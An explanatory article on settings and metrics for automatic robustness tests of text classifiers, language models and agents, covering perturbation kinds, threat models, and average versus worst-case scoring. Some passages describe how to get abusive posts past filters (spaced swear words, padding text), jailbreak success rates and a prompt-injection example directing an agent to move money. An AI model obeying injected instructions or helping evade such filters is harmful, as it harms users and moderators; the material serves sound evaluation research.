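# Settings and Metrics for Automatic Robustness Tests That Reflect Real Use

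## What is an automatic robustness test, and what does its protocol have to fix?

An automatic robustness test measures how well a machine-learning model keeps behaving correctly when its inputs change in ways that should not matter or that someone has chosen to mislead it. A program alters the inputs, runs the model on them and counts the failures, so one tester can try thousands of cases without writing them by hand. Researchers developed much of the method for spam filters, image classifiers and text classifiers. Evaluators now apply it to large language models and to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating software such as a booking system.

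A sentiment classifier makes a simple first case. It is a model that takes in a film review and outputs a label, positive or negative. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, the paper behind a testing toolkit called RobTest, use this review as their example: "I watch a smart, sweet and playful romantic comedy." A program can turn it into, among others:

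- a version with typing errors, "I watch a smart, swet adn playful romantic comedy";
- a version with a synonym, "naughty" in place of "playful";
- a version with an irrelevant sentence at the end, "True is not False."

Most readers would still call the review positive after each change (though "naughty" is only a loose synonym), and a robust classifier should agree with them. Each change is a perturbation, and the altered review it produces is a variant of the original.

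The perturbation degree is the amount of the input that changed. Its scale depends on the kind of change, so a degree of 0.1 means little unless the scale is known. For synonyms, RobTest divides the number of replaced words by the total number of words, so the "naughty" version has a degree of one in nine, or 0.11. Typing errors have two scales. If the tester is imitating an ordinary user, the degree is again the share of words affected, here two in nine, or 0.22. If the tester is imitating an attacker, the degree is the number of single-character edits divided by the length of the text, which is three in 51, or about 0.06, for the same misspelled review. For an added sentence, RobTest uses one minus the similarity between numerical representations of the two texts.

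An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make a model err. Research papers often narrow this to an altered version of an input that the model had handled correctly. If a classifier *f* gives a text *x* its correct label *y*, the perturbed text *x* + δ is adversarial when *f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *y*. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, preferred the wider sense, in which the attacker may also build the input from scratch. They still require that an adversary supplied the input, so a customer's accidental mistake is not an adversarial example even if the classifier mislabels it. The RobTest paper applies the term more loosely, to every variant its program generates, including imitations of honest typing errors.

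If there is an attacker, the tester needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For example, someone trying to get an abusive post past a filter wants the post to appear, sees only whether the site accepts it, and can reword it freely as long as it still insults its target. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that a claim of robustness without a threat model is either impossible or trivially easy to refute, because it doesn't specify which inputs count.

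An evaluation setting is the set of conditions under which the test runs: which inputs the program imitates, what information about the model it can use, and how many tries it gets. A metric turns the outcomes into a number. Once fixed, the settings and metrics make up the evaluation protocol. Suppose the classifier labels the misspelled review and the "naughty" review correctly but fails on the one with the added sentence. Its score on this review is two thirds if the metric averages over variants, but zero if the metric requires a correct answer on every variant.

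### Where the usual protocol came from

*Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, traces it to attacks on spam filters in 2004, where the attacker and the motive were obvious. Later testing habits come mostly from work on images. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues took pictures that a classifier had labelled correctly and changed the pixels so slightly that the pictures looked the same to a person, but the classifier labelled them differently. Many papers followed, and Gilmer and colleagues cite seventy that treat resistance to such restricted changes as a gain in security. One group would propose a defence and another would break it, usually soon afterwards.

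The protocol suits that contest because a defence paper claims that no attack within some limit will succeed, and one success refutes that claim. The tester therefore searches for a single perturbation that works on each input, and counts the input as a failure if they find one. The limit on the size of the change stands in for the assumption that the change leaves the correct answer the same.

The limit may have little to do with real attackers. Gilmer and colleagues called the defence literature's problems "toy games" and gave the example of a pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector. The pirate has no reason to keep the changes invisible and can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers don't mind. Carlini and colleagues concede that limits of this kind match real threats poorly, but defend them because a model that fails under small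 changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones. Their argument doesn't show that a model that withstands small changes will withstand realistic ones, so a good score is only weak evidence of safety in use.

The image protocol fit text even less well than it fit images. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) points out that people rarely notice a slight change to pixels, but both people and grammar checkers spot an invalid word at once. A changed word can also change the correct answer. Researchers working on text still kept the protocol. They searched for one misleading variant per input, tried to keep the change inconspicuous, and reported the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that fooled the model. Papers were considered better if they reported a higher rate. In the RobTest paper, Chen and colleagues describe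 this contest as centred on algorithms. They give the example of someone who only wants to know whether a model is robust, picks an attack by intuition, gets an accuracy of 62.87%, and has little idea what to do with it.

### What a deployer wants to know

A deployer, the company or agency that puts a model to work, usually starts by asking how often the model will fail. Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, asks what percentage of bookings will succeed if a travel-booking agent runs 1,000 times on varied phrasings of the same request, with occasional failures in the airline's software. One contrived sentence that defeats the agent shows that a failure exists, but not how often customers will run into it. For a filter against abusive posts, however, whether a failure exists may matter more than how often it occurs, since a determined poster will keep trying until something gets through.

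Carlini and colleagues list three common reasons for testing:

- to defend a system against people who will actually attack it;
- to estimate worst-case behaviour even where there is no attacker;
- to measure how far machine learning still is from human abilities, since small perturbations can push a model with superhuman accuracy down to random guessing.

They argue for the worst-case purpose because random trials can miss rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, and the tester cannot tell the system from one that never fails. A deliberate search might find the failure.

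The reason for testing affects the method. Someone protecting a particular spam filter from outsiders can assume that they do not see its inner workings. Someone probing the worst case of a self-driving car's vision has no reason to withhold that information from the test. Carlini and colleagues nevertheless insist that all three purposes require estimating the model's greatest vulnerability, and therefore using the most thorough adversary available. Their list of purposes does not include finding a percentage like the travel company's.

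It does have a place in the scheme of Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, an earlier paper from the group behind RobTest. They separate four roles that adversarial text plays in research, and complain that most papers mix them:

- security, where the text exposes weaknesses that real attackers could use;
- evaluation, where it measures how a model copes with the diverse inputs of its users;
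- explanation, where it helps to show how a model reaches its decisions;
- data augmentation, where developers add it to the training data to make the model better.

Each role needs its own rules. For augmentation, changes should be small and sentences well formed, because the model will learn from them. An attacker wants to get a message through with its meaning intact and without hundreds of attempts, and cares less about polished wording. In one example, a crude complaint involving a toaster, a published attack method replaced "toaster" with "wassailer". A realistic attacker puts a space in the middle of the swear word and adds "peace peace peace" at the end. Attackers also see only the filter's verdicts, while people who test a model to improve it should be able to inspect its internals.

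The group then tried existing attacks under rules meant for security. The targets were classifiers built on BERT, a language model, for tasks such as detecting spam and offensive tweets, and each attack could see only the classifier's verdicts. Every established attack did worse than in the paper that had introduced it. On the offensive tweets, BERT-Attack, which swaps in words that a language model finds plausible in context, succeeded 56.8% of the time and used about 139 queries per attempt. ROCKET, the group's own collection of crude tricks, succeeded 72.4% of the time with about 19 queries. Annotators also rated how well the toxic messages kept their meaning, on a scale up to 2, and gave BERT-Attack 0.35 and ROCKET 1.98. The group was evaluating its own method, however, and on only one kind of model. An older character-scrambling attack also beat ROCKET's success rate on these tweets,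 reaching 85.4% at its strongest setting, though its messages kept much less of their meaning. Still, these results show that BERT-Attack, despite its sophistication, is a poor imitation of a person trying to post abuse.

### RobTest's complaints

In the RobTest paper the group moved from security to evaluation, and it had three complaints about the way researchers were testing text models.

One complaint was that testers relied on a single attack or a fixed dataset of hard cases. Either covers only a few of the ways inputs vary, and a model that copes with changed word endings may still fail on typing errors. RobTest therefore runs eight kinds of perturbation. Later evidence from *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), which covers 41 language models sorting users' requests into categories, supports the complaint. Among the 28 models with competitive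 accuracy, putting everything in lower case did no measurable harm and removing punctuation did almost none, while typing errors did the most harm and affected the models very unevenly. A tester who had tried only lower case would have passed all 28. Testing accuracy on clean text would not have been enough either, because Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the best accuracy there, yet typing errors lowered its accuracy nearly nine times as much as they lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's. The study used 500 requests and one random draw of errors, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

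Another complaint was that robustness tests inherited their settings and metrics from research on attack and defence. Most attack papers assume that the attacker sees only the model's confidence scores, but practitioners testing their own model can usually see all of it. Most also report only worst-case performance, which falls towards zero for nearly every model at high degrees of perturbation, making models hard to compare. RobTest offers several levels of access to the model and adds an average score. It also drops the requirement that changes be imperceptible, because real users' typing errors are visible.

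The last complaint was about invalid test cases, variants whose correct answer no longer matches the test's label or whose meaning has drifted. In one BERT-Attack variant, the opening of a review changed from "I love the way" to "I hate the way", but the label stayed "positive". A classifier that correctly answers "negative" is then marked wrong. The group had annotators check variants from three representative attacks, and the annotators accepted fewer than a third from each. This seems the most damaging of the complaints, because even a narrow test can be accurate about what it covers, but not if it is full of invalid cases.

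RobTest's experiments used two sizes of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, trained to classify film reviews, news and toxic comments. The group took 1,000 test inputs from each dataset and generated at least 100 variants of each input at every perturbation degree. These classifiers are now outdated, so their scores are of little use for choosing a model today.

### The same questions for language models and agents

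The questions that arise in testing classifiers also apply to AI agents. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. They ran each task five times, wrote five paraphrases of each instruction, made the agents' software tools fail with a probability of 0.2, and changed details such as the format of the data that the tools return. For each kind of change, the score is accuracy under the change divided by accuracy without it, capped at 1. Most models scored close to 1 on tool failures and changed formats, but their scores on paraphrased instructions still differed. A model could recover from a broken connection but fail when "cancel my subscription" was reworded as "end my plan". The newest models did only modestly better.

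Gupta found a similar weakness in a smaller test of 20 tasks on older models. Success fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when the requests contained rewordings, mid-task corrections and irrelevant remarks similar to "True is not False." The choice between average and worst-case metrics also arises for agents, and the survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) defines both success rates under perturbation.

Rabanser and colleagues leave deliberate attacks out of their study, but *Defining AI Agents* (2026) counts resistance to attack as a fourth kind of agent robustness, alongside robustness to tool failures, changed environments and reworded instructions. Its example is prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds the agent an instruction to do something unauthorised, such as moving $5,000 out of the user's bank account. An agent can do well on reworded instructions and badly against attacks, so calling it "robust"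 means little without specifying which kind of robustness was tested.

Public bodies have started to write guidance for tests of this general type. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from NIST, the US standards institute, names deployers among its main readers. *Best Practice* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It covers capability tests and leaves out attacks and agents, but its main advice also applies to robustness tests. It recommends that evaluators settle the purpose first, because every later decision depends on it, and then match the conditions of real use as closely as is practical and affordable.

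For a robustness test, those later decisions are the following:

- whose inputs the program imitates, which means where the original inputs come from, which kinds of perturbation it applies and, if there is an attacker, under what threat model;
- how large the perturbations may be, on which scale, and how the tester checks that a variant is still a valid test case;
- the access level, meaning whether the program works from fixed rules alone or may also use the model's confidence scores or its internal gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes in the input;
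- how many variants and attempts each input gets, how often the tester repeats a run (an agent may succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time), and how much computing the whole test may use;
- who or what acts as the judge of failure, which is easy when the output is a label and harder for an agent, where Gupta's program looks in the reservation records for a confirmed booking in the right passenger's name;
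- which metric combines the outcomes, and whether the accuracy on unaltered inputs appears beside it, since without that figure a reader cannot tell a fragile model from one that was weak to begin with.

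## Whose inputs should the test imitate?

A program that alters inputs imitates somebody, even if the tester hasn't decided whom. Ordinary users make mistakes unintentionally and don't know where the model is weak, so a program that imitates them should make each kind of mistake about as often as they do. Attackers look for an input that makes the model fail and can reuse it once they find it, so a program that imitates them should search for changes that cause failures, however rarely anyone would make those changes by accident.

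### RobTest's eight kinds of perturbation

Chen and colleagues tagged each kind of perturbation in RobTest as "general" if such inputs come mainly from ordinary users, "malicious" if they come mainly from attackers, or both. The examples below all alter the review of the romantic comedy.

| Kind | What the program does | Example | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | deletes, inserts, replaces, swaps or repeats a character | "swet adn playful" | both |
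| Glyph | substitutes characters that look similar | "ŝmârt" for "smart" | both |
| Phonetic | changes the spelling but keeps the sound | "wotch" for "watch" | both |
| Synonym | substitutes a related word from a dictionary | "naughty" for "playful" | general |
| Contextual | substitutes a word that a language model finds plausible in that place | "teleplay" for "comedy" | general |
| Inflection | changes the grammatical form of words | "watched" for "watch" | general |
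| Syntax | rebuilds the whole sentence | "In my eyes will be a witty, sweet romantic comedy." | general |
| Distraction | adds irrelevant text at the end | "True is not False." | malicious |

The group chose these eight kinds of change by three criteria. Each had to reasonably simulate common inputs from real users or attackers. Each also had to be representative, meaning that researchers had studied it for a long time and built many similar methods. Together, the eight had to test a variety of abilities. The second criterion is a doubtful guide to real use, since researchers may have studied a kind of change for years mainly because it is easy to program. The eight leave out dictation errors, autocorrect mistakes and mid-sentence switches between languages, which are all common in everyday messages.

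For the three kinds with both tags, the program changes at most one character per word when it imitates a user. When it imitates an attacker, only the total number of edits is limited, so it can make several edits to the word that matters most.

Some of the tags are debatable. Distraction is tagged as purely malicious, yet Gupta added irrelevant remarks to travel requests because customers make them. The glyph kind is tagged as general, although few English speakers would type "ŝmârt" by accident. And someone trying to get an insult past a filter may well use a synonym. A tester would do better to assign the tags for each product than to copy them.

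### Do the changes have to go unnoticed?

RobTest still broke with custom in 2023 when it dropped the imperceptibility requirement. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) calls imperceptibility "necessary" for an adversarial attack. Asking people what they notice is expensive, so researchers enforce the requirement through substitutes such as a cap on the number of changed words. The earlier survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* concluded that an attack on a real system must be both unnoticeable and grammatical, because people and grammar checkers easily catch invalid words.

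That conclusion looks weak for a filter against abusive posts. The person who receives the insult never sees an unaltered version, so a swear word with a space in the middle still works as an insult. A spammer can likewise tolerate odd spelling as long as the recipient understands the offer and finds the link. Chen and colleagues concluded in 2022 that researchers who claim to study security should use tasks such as these, where somebody has a motive to attack.

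A grammar checker doesn't justify the requirement either. If the site runs one in front of its filter, the checker is part of the system, and the tester should attack both together. If the site doesn't run one, the attacker has no reason to worry about grammar. Blocking every post with bad spelling would also silence many ordinary users. The requirement makes even less sense when the program imitates those users, since it would rule out their visible typing errors.

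The case is different when the text has to deceive its reader. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) gives the examples of fake news and phishing, where a message fails if the reader suspects something is wrong. In the study, 378 people read short film and service reviews, some altered by one of nine published word-substitution attacks. Participants suspected that a computer had altered 60.33% of the altered reviews and 21.43% of the untouched ones. The questionnaire had told them that some texts were computer-altered, which probably made them warier than someone going through email, and a review is not a phishing message. Even so, an attentive reader would be likely to suspect many texts altered by these attacks.

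A phisher needs text that reads naturally, but it doesn't have to stay close to an original. In the same study, participants suspected 86.8% of the altered reviews whose meaning they rated "not clear" and only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear". A phisher can get clear prose by writing a new email from scratch. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that the right criteria depend on the threat model, so the papers disagree less than their titles suggest. The tester has to consider who reads the text after the model has processed it. Abusive text only has to be understandable to its victim, but text meant to get past a fraud victim or a human moderator must not seem strange to them.

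### What ordinary noise does to a model

Some robustness tests imitate users' honest mistakes. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) argued that adversarial examples are worst cases that seldom occur in real use, and that most methods for making them need access to the model's internals. They wrote fourteen perturbations that need no such access, including typing errors, repeated words and wrong verb forms, and used them to test four language models on five tasks. RoBERTa's accuracy on film reviews fell from 94.0% to between 75% and 80% with random single-character errors and to 64.0% with common misspellings from a Wikipedia list, but only to 90.1% with a repeated word. The misspelling program replaced every word that was on the list, so the larger drop may come partly from the number of words it changed.

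ELMo, the weakest model tested on clean text, was sometimes the most accurate on text with errors. When sorting questions by type, ELMo scored 84.8% and RoBERTa 93.1% on clean text, but with randomly inserted letters ELMo scored 80.4% and RoBERTa 79.2%. ELMo builds its representation of a word from single characters, so one wrong letter leaves most of its input intact.

Most newer models read text as tokens, which are whole words or common pieces of words, and a misspelling can break a familiar token into rare fragments. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, measured the effect on four open models with seven to nine billion parameters, using 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning benchmarks. They altered 10% of the words in each prompt. On school mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-9B scored:

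- 84.5% on the original text;
- 84.0% with fillers such as "um" and "you know";
- 70.6% with letters replaced by their neighbours on the keyboard;
- 56.9% with adjacent letters swapped.

Some of these typos hit a numeral and so changed the question itself, which makes the loss on mathematics look worse than it is.

Keyboard errors also lowered the scores of larger models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lost an average of 9.3 points across the four benchmarks, and 14.7 points when it reasoned at length before answering, though that comparison used only 100 examples per benchmark. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found a small effect in the opposite direction. Under three kinds of word damage, step-by-step reasoning cut the average loss of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Neither result suggests that a deployer can count on reasoning to make typing errors harmless.

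How the text reaches the model matters a great deal. Zhu and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B on 100 mathematics problems, with different types of error in 10% of the words. It solved 95% of the clean problems, 93% with the sound-alike words that speech recognition produces, 91% with the misread characters typical of scanned documents, and 79% with swapped letters. The sample is small, but a company testing a voice assistant with swapped letters would be measuring a problem its customers rarely have.

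Some systems act on a model's decision only if its confidence passes a threshold, and leave the rest to a person. Noise can also undermine this safeguard. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), the tester set thresholds on clean text to meet a 95% standard. Every system met the standard on new clean text but missed it on noisy text. The tester also searched for damaging typos against one of the models, as an attacker would, and a few typos were enough to overturn confident decisions.

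### Changes to the wording and format of a prompt

Users also vary their phrasing, add unnecessary context, and paste in stray quotation marks. Romanou and colleagues applied such changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the loss in percentage points for four of their eight models. Each figure is for the most harmful perturbation in its group, so the typical loss is smaller.

| Model | Typos and other word damage | Stray characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
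|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Damage to words hurt every model by a similar amount, while the figures in the other columns vary widely. People's own rewordings could do more harm than the low figures for paraphrase suggest. GPT-4o, another language model, wrote the paraphrases, and as Romanou and colleagues point out, it may have put the questions into a standard style that is easier for models.

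The study also separates two reasons why a model's results vary. Some questions are hard for it however the tester words them, and others it gets right under one wording and wrong under another. If *Y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total variance splits into two parts:

Var(*Y*) = variance between questions + average variance within a question.

The brittleness score is the average variance within questions divided by the total variance. For example, on a two-question test, a model might always answer one question correctly and answer the other correctly under half of the wordings. Its overall accuracy is 0.75 and the total variance is 0.1875. The variance is 0 within the first question and 0.25 within the second, an average of 0.125, so the brittleness score is two thirds. The score was around one half for most of the open models and above one quarter for the commercial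 ones. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so these scores include any randomness in the models' answers and are upper limits on the effect of wording.

Part of the models' apparent sensitivity to wording may come from how their answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks using twelve differently worded templates. Many earlier studies had scored multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options, or had looked for an answer in one exact format. Under the probability method, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model judged whether the written answer matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to about half a point. The judge made almost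 no difference on a mathematics benchmark whose scoring program already recognised equivalent expressions.

This is good evidence that careless scoring had inflated earlier results, but some sensitivity remains. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, using one model per benchmark. On 73% of the questions, all twelve templates led to the same verdict. On the other 27%, the same model was right under some templates and wrong under others, even though its settings ruled out random variation. Such changes can cancel out in an average, but a customer can still get a wrong answer because of how they worded the question.

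The study also didn't test misspelled questions. Under Zhu and colleagues' scoring, filler words caused almost no loss and typos caused a large one, so strict scoring probably can't explain the whole effect of typos. It is a more plausible explanation for the 21.6 points that Llama 3.1 8B lost to stray characters, because the test expected only an answer letter and a small model can easily fail to keep to that format.

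A judge adds some instability of its own. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that rewording a judge's instructions can change its verdicts and sometimes reverse the ranking of the models it is judging. Combining the verdicts from several wordings made the results steadier. *JudgeSense* (2026) adds that a judge may give different verdicts on an identical prompt, so a tester should first repeat the same prompt to measure how much of the disagreement is noise.

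### Finding out what real inputs look like

To predict how often users will run into a failure, a test needs the same mix of inputs as the model receives in real use, which is called the deployment distribution. The tester can take a random sample of real inputs, have people mark the kinds of error in them, and set the program to reproduce those kinds at the same rates. A simpler way is to test each kind of input separately and weight the results by how common each kind is. Suppose 80% of messages are clean, 15% contain typos and 5% are dictated, and the model handles 95%, 85% and 93% of these correctly. Its expected accuracy is 0.80 × 95% + 0.15 × 85% + 0.05 × 93%, or 93.4%, compared with 85% on a test made up entirely of messages with typos.

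Logs from the live product are the most direct source for the weights, though they have several gaps:

- They show what people typed, and someone has to guess what they meant.
- Customers who gave up after a bad answer stop appearing, so the inputs that the model handles worst may be too rare in the sample.
- Those who stayed may have learned to phrase things the way the old model liked.
- A filter's logs list an abusive post that got through as harmless, unless somebody reported it.

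A new product has no logs. A beta test, in which a limited group tries the product before its release, supplies some real inputs, and the tester can ask participants what they meant. But volunteers tend to be keener and more practised than the average customer, and they are often exploring the product rather than hurrying to get something done. Few of them will behave like a determined attacker.

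The tester can also use errors that other people have made. WikiTypos, for example, collects them from Wikipedia's edit history. It contains only mistakes that an editor noticed and corrected, includes some edits that changed the meaning, and doesn't show how often a particular product's users make each mistake. Errors also don't carry over well between languages. Chinese users often type a word's sound and then choose its characters from a list, where they can pick the wrong ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) treats Japanese as needing its own error patterns for a similar reason.

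In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to generate realistic errors instead, using MulTypo, a program based on each language's keyboard layout. It puts more errors in long words and towards the end of a word, and it swaps two letters only if a typist would type them with different hands. On average, English speakers judged 10.0 of 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 when the errors were generated without regard to the keyboard. MulTypo covers only physical keyboards, so it misses touchscreen slips and the wrong words that autocorrect inserts.

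Realistic typos lowered mathematics scores less than random ones did. With typos in 40% of the words, a small Gemma model solved 26.0% of a set of mathematics problems when the errors were random, 36.2% when they came from Wikipedia and 42.7% when they came from MulTypo. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because the models' training text already contained realistic errors. But MulTypo leaves numbers unchanged, which may explain part of its higher score. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the three methods gave nearly the same result. The effect of typos also varied by language. With typos in 10% of the words, the Gemma models lost nothing in English and 11.9% of their score in Russian, so an English test would have been a poor guide to their performance in a Russian product.

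### When the mix is unknown

Often a tester has none of these sources, or doesn't trust them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, propose to replace the single assumed mix with a set of mixes that the tester considers possible, and to report the lowest score that any of them gives. For a classifier *f*, an input *x* with the correct label *y*, and a random perturbation δ drawn from a distribution ω, ordinary probabilistic robustness is the chance of a correct answer:

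PR(*x*, ω) = P(*f*(*x* + δ) = *y*), with δ drawn from ω.

The new measure takes the minimum over the set Ω of admissible distributions (strictly the infimum, the greatest lower bound):

NPPR(*x*) = min PR(*x*, ω), over all ω in Ω.

Averaged over the inputs, it is no higher than the ordinary score for any distribution in the set and no lower than the worst-case score, which counts an input as a success only if no permitted perturbation makes the model fail.

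The score depends on which mixes the tester considers possible, as a simplified example with one mix for all inputs shows. Suppose a model is right on 95% of inputs with typos, 90% of paraphrased ones and 70% of those with an unusual format. A tester who assumes equal shares reports 85%. One who knows only that typos make up at least half of the altered inputs has to allow for the other half all having an unusual format, and reports 82.5%. One who knows nothing about the shares reports 70%. The method therefore lets testers use partial knowledge without inventing exact percentages. They must still decide which mixes are possible, and a set of mixes that omits dictated text will give a misleadingly high score for a voice assistant.

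Wang and colleagues tested the idea only on image classifiers. They trained a small neural network to produce noise, up to a fixed size, that made a classifier fail as often as possible. The network could choose only among mixtures of a few bell-shaped distributions, so other noise may make the classifier fail more often. Text would need a different search, because a small amount of numerical noise can't be added to a word.

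The measure suits a product whose users are honest but unfamiliar. An attacker can repeatedly send the one input that works every time, so a set of distributions that accounts for attackers must include some that put all their weight on a single perturbation. The lowest score across the set then equals the worst-case score.

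## Should the score report the average case, the worst case or something between?

RobTest makes at least 100 variants of each of 1,000 inputs at every perturbation degree, so each degree yields at least 100,000 right or wrong answers. Two reasonable ways of combining them into one score can give results as far apart as 90% and 36%.

Suppose a test has *n* original inputs and *k* variants of each. Let *c*(*i*, *j*) be 1 if the model handles variant *j* of input *i* correctly, and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

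average score = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (1/*k*) Σⱼ *c*(*i*, *j*)

worst-case score = (1/*n*) Σᵢ minⱼ *c*(*i*, *j*)

The worst-case score counts an input as correct only if the model gets every variant of it right, so it can never exceed the average score. For a single input, the average over its variants estimates its probabilistic robustness, a measure that *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) traces to 2018 work on neural networks by Webb and colleagues.

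The table gives both scores, in percent, from Chen and colleagues for the smaller RoBERTa model on film reviews with an attacker's typing errors. The rule-based program places the errors without using the model. The score-based program first uses the model's confidence scores to find the words that matter most, then puts errors in those.

| Perturbation degree | Rule-based, average | Rule-based, worst case | Score-based, average | Score-based, worst case |
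|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| 0.05 | 90.1 | 35.5 | 71.7 | 66.3 |
| 0.1 | 84.5 | 13.5 | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| 0.2 | 73.5 | 2.1 | 54.6 | 29.7 |
| 0.3 | 65.5 | 0.4 | 53.9 | 18.8 |
| 0.4 | 60.6 | 0.2 | 51.5 | 11.8 |
| 0.5 | 56.9 | 0.1 | 48.9 | 7.3 |
| 0.6 | 54.4 | 0.1 | 48.0 | 5.8 |

The averages level off near 50%, which is roughly what guessing between two labels would achieve. The rule-based worst-case score has almost nowhere left to fall after a degree of 0.2. (The score-based program lowers the average more and the worst case less, probably because it damages only a few important words and so tries a narrower range of changes.)

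RobTest's results support the complaint that near-zero worst-case scores make models hard to compare. At a degree of 0.2, the larger RoBERTa model has the same worst-case score as the smaller one (2.1%) but a higher average (77.7% against 73.5%). But at a degree of 0.05, the worst-case scores are further apart (42.9% against 35.5%) than the averages (92.2% against 90.1%). Zhao and colleagues, however, found that size did not guarantee robustness to typing errors among 18 newer open models.

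### Where the failures fall

At a degree of 0.05, the smaller model labels 90.1% of the rule-based variants correctly, but it gets every variant right for only 35.5% of the reviews. If every variant of every review had the same 9.9% chance of failing, independently of the others, the model would get all 100 variants of a review right with a probability of 0.901^100, or about 0.00003, and would most likely not do so for any of the 1,000 reviews. It did so for about 355, so the failures must cluster in some of the reviews.

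Part of the clustering comes from reviews that the model mislabels even when they are unaltered. These make up 4.7% of the reviews, and the model probably mislabels most of their variants too. If it mislabels all of those variants, they account for 4.7 of the 9.9 points. The other 5.2 points then come from the 59.8% of reviews that the model labels correctly when clean but gets wrong in at least one variant. On average, it mislabels about 9% of the variants of these reviews. Most misspellings of a vulnerable review therefore do no harm, but an attacker who keeps misspelling it at random will probably succeed before long.

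### More tries, lower score

If a variant fails with probability *p*, it survives with probability 1 − *p*. If the variants are independent, all *k* of them survive with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If an input fails on 1% of its possible variants, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1% with one try, 9.6% with ten, 63.4% with a hundred and 99.996% with a thousand. A tester can therefore lower a model's worst-case score just by making more variants.

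The same formula applies to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a language model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Testers commonly count a goal as achieved if any of up to *K* responses satisfies the judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. It also notes that the formula may not hold if the attacker learns from each refusal or if goals differ in difficulty.

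The worst-case score falls more slowly as variants are added when some inputs are harder than others. If input *i* has its own failure rate *p*ᵢ, the expected worst-case score after *k* variants is the average of (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k* over the inputs. Suppose half the inputs never fail and the other half fail on 2% of variants. The average score is 99%, the same as if every input failed on 1%. The worst-case score, however, is 56.6% after 100 variants, compared with 36.6% if every input failed on 1%. After 1,000 variants it is still 50%, compared with nearly zero.

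*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) applies the same mathematics to language models that make repeated attempts at a set of problems. Each problem's chance of remaining unsolved shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, but the share of problems still unsolved can shrink much more slowly, as a power of that number, if enough of the problems have success rates close to zero. In a robustness test, finding a failure counts as a success. If failure rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, a share of 1/(*k* + 1) of the inputs will show no failure after *k* variants. Testing ten times as many variants then leaves about a tenth as many such inputs, but the tester can never conclude that they are safe. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) points out that a clean record means only that no adversarial example has been found yet. The worst-case score from a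 test is thus an upper limit on the true worst-case score.

The number of runs matters in the same way for agents, because their results can vary from run to run. *Bank-World* (2026) ran agents eight times on each of 25 banking tasks. In one setting, an agent built on Google's Gemini completed 19 tasks at least once but none all eight times, while one built on Anthropic's Opus completed 17 at least once and six all eight times. Gemini therefore ranks higher if one success in eight is enough, but Opus does if the bank needs a task done properly every time. Opus's failures were also concentrated in certain tasks. Its estimated chance of succeeding twice in a row was 32.7%. If the tasks had been equally hard, it would have succeeded eight times in a row on only about 1% of them, but it did so on 24%.

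### A tolerated share of failures

Many deployers want something between these two scores. One proposal is to let each input fail on a small share of its variants. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, call that share the tolerance level, ρ, and count an input *x* with the correct label *y* as robust if

P(*f*(*x* + δ) = *y*) ≥ 1 − ρ,

where the perturbation δ comes from a chosen distribution. The score is the share of inputs that meet this condition. An input that fails on 1% of its variants counts as robust at a 5% tolerance, but not at a tolerance of 0.5%.

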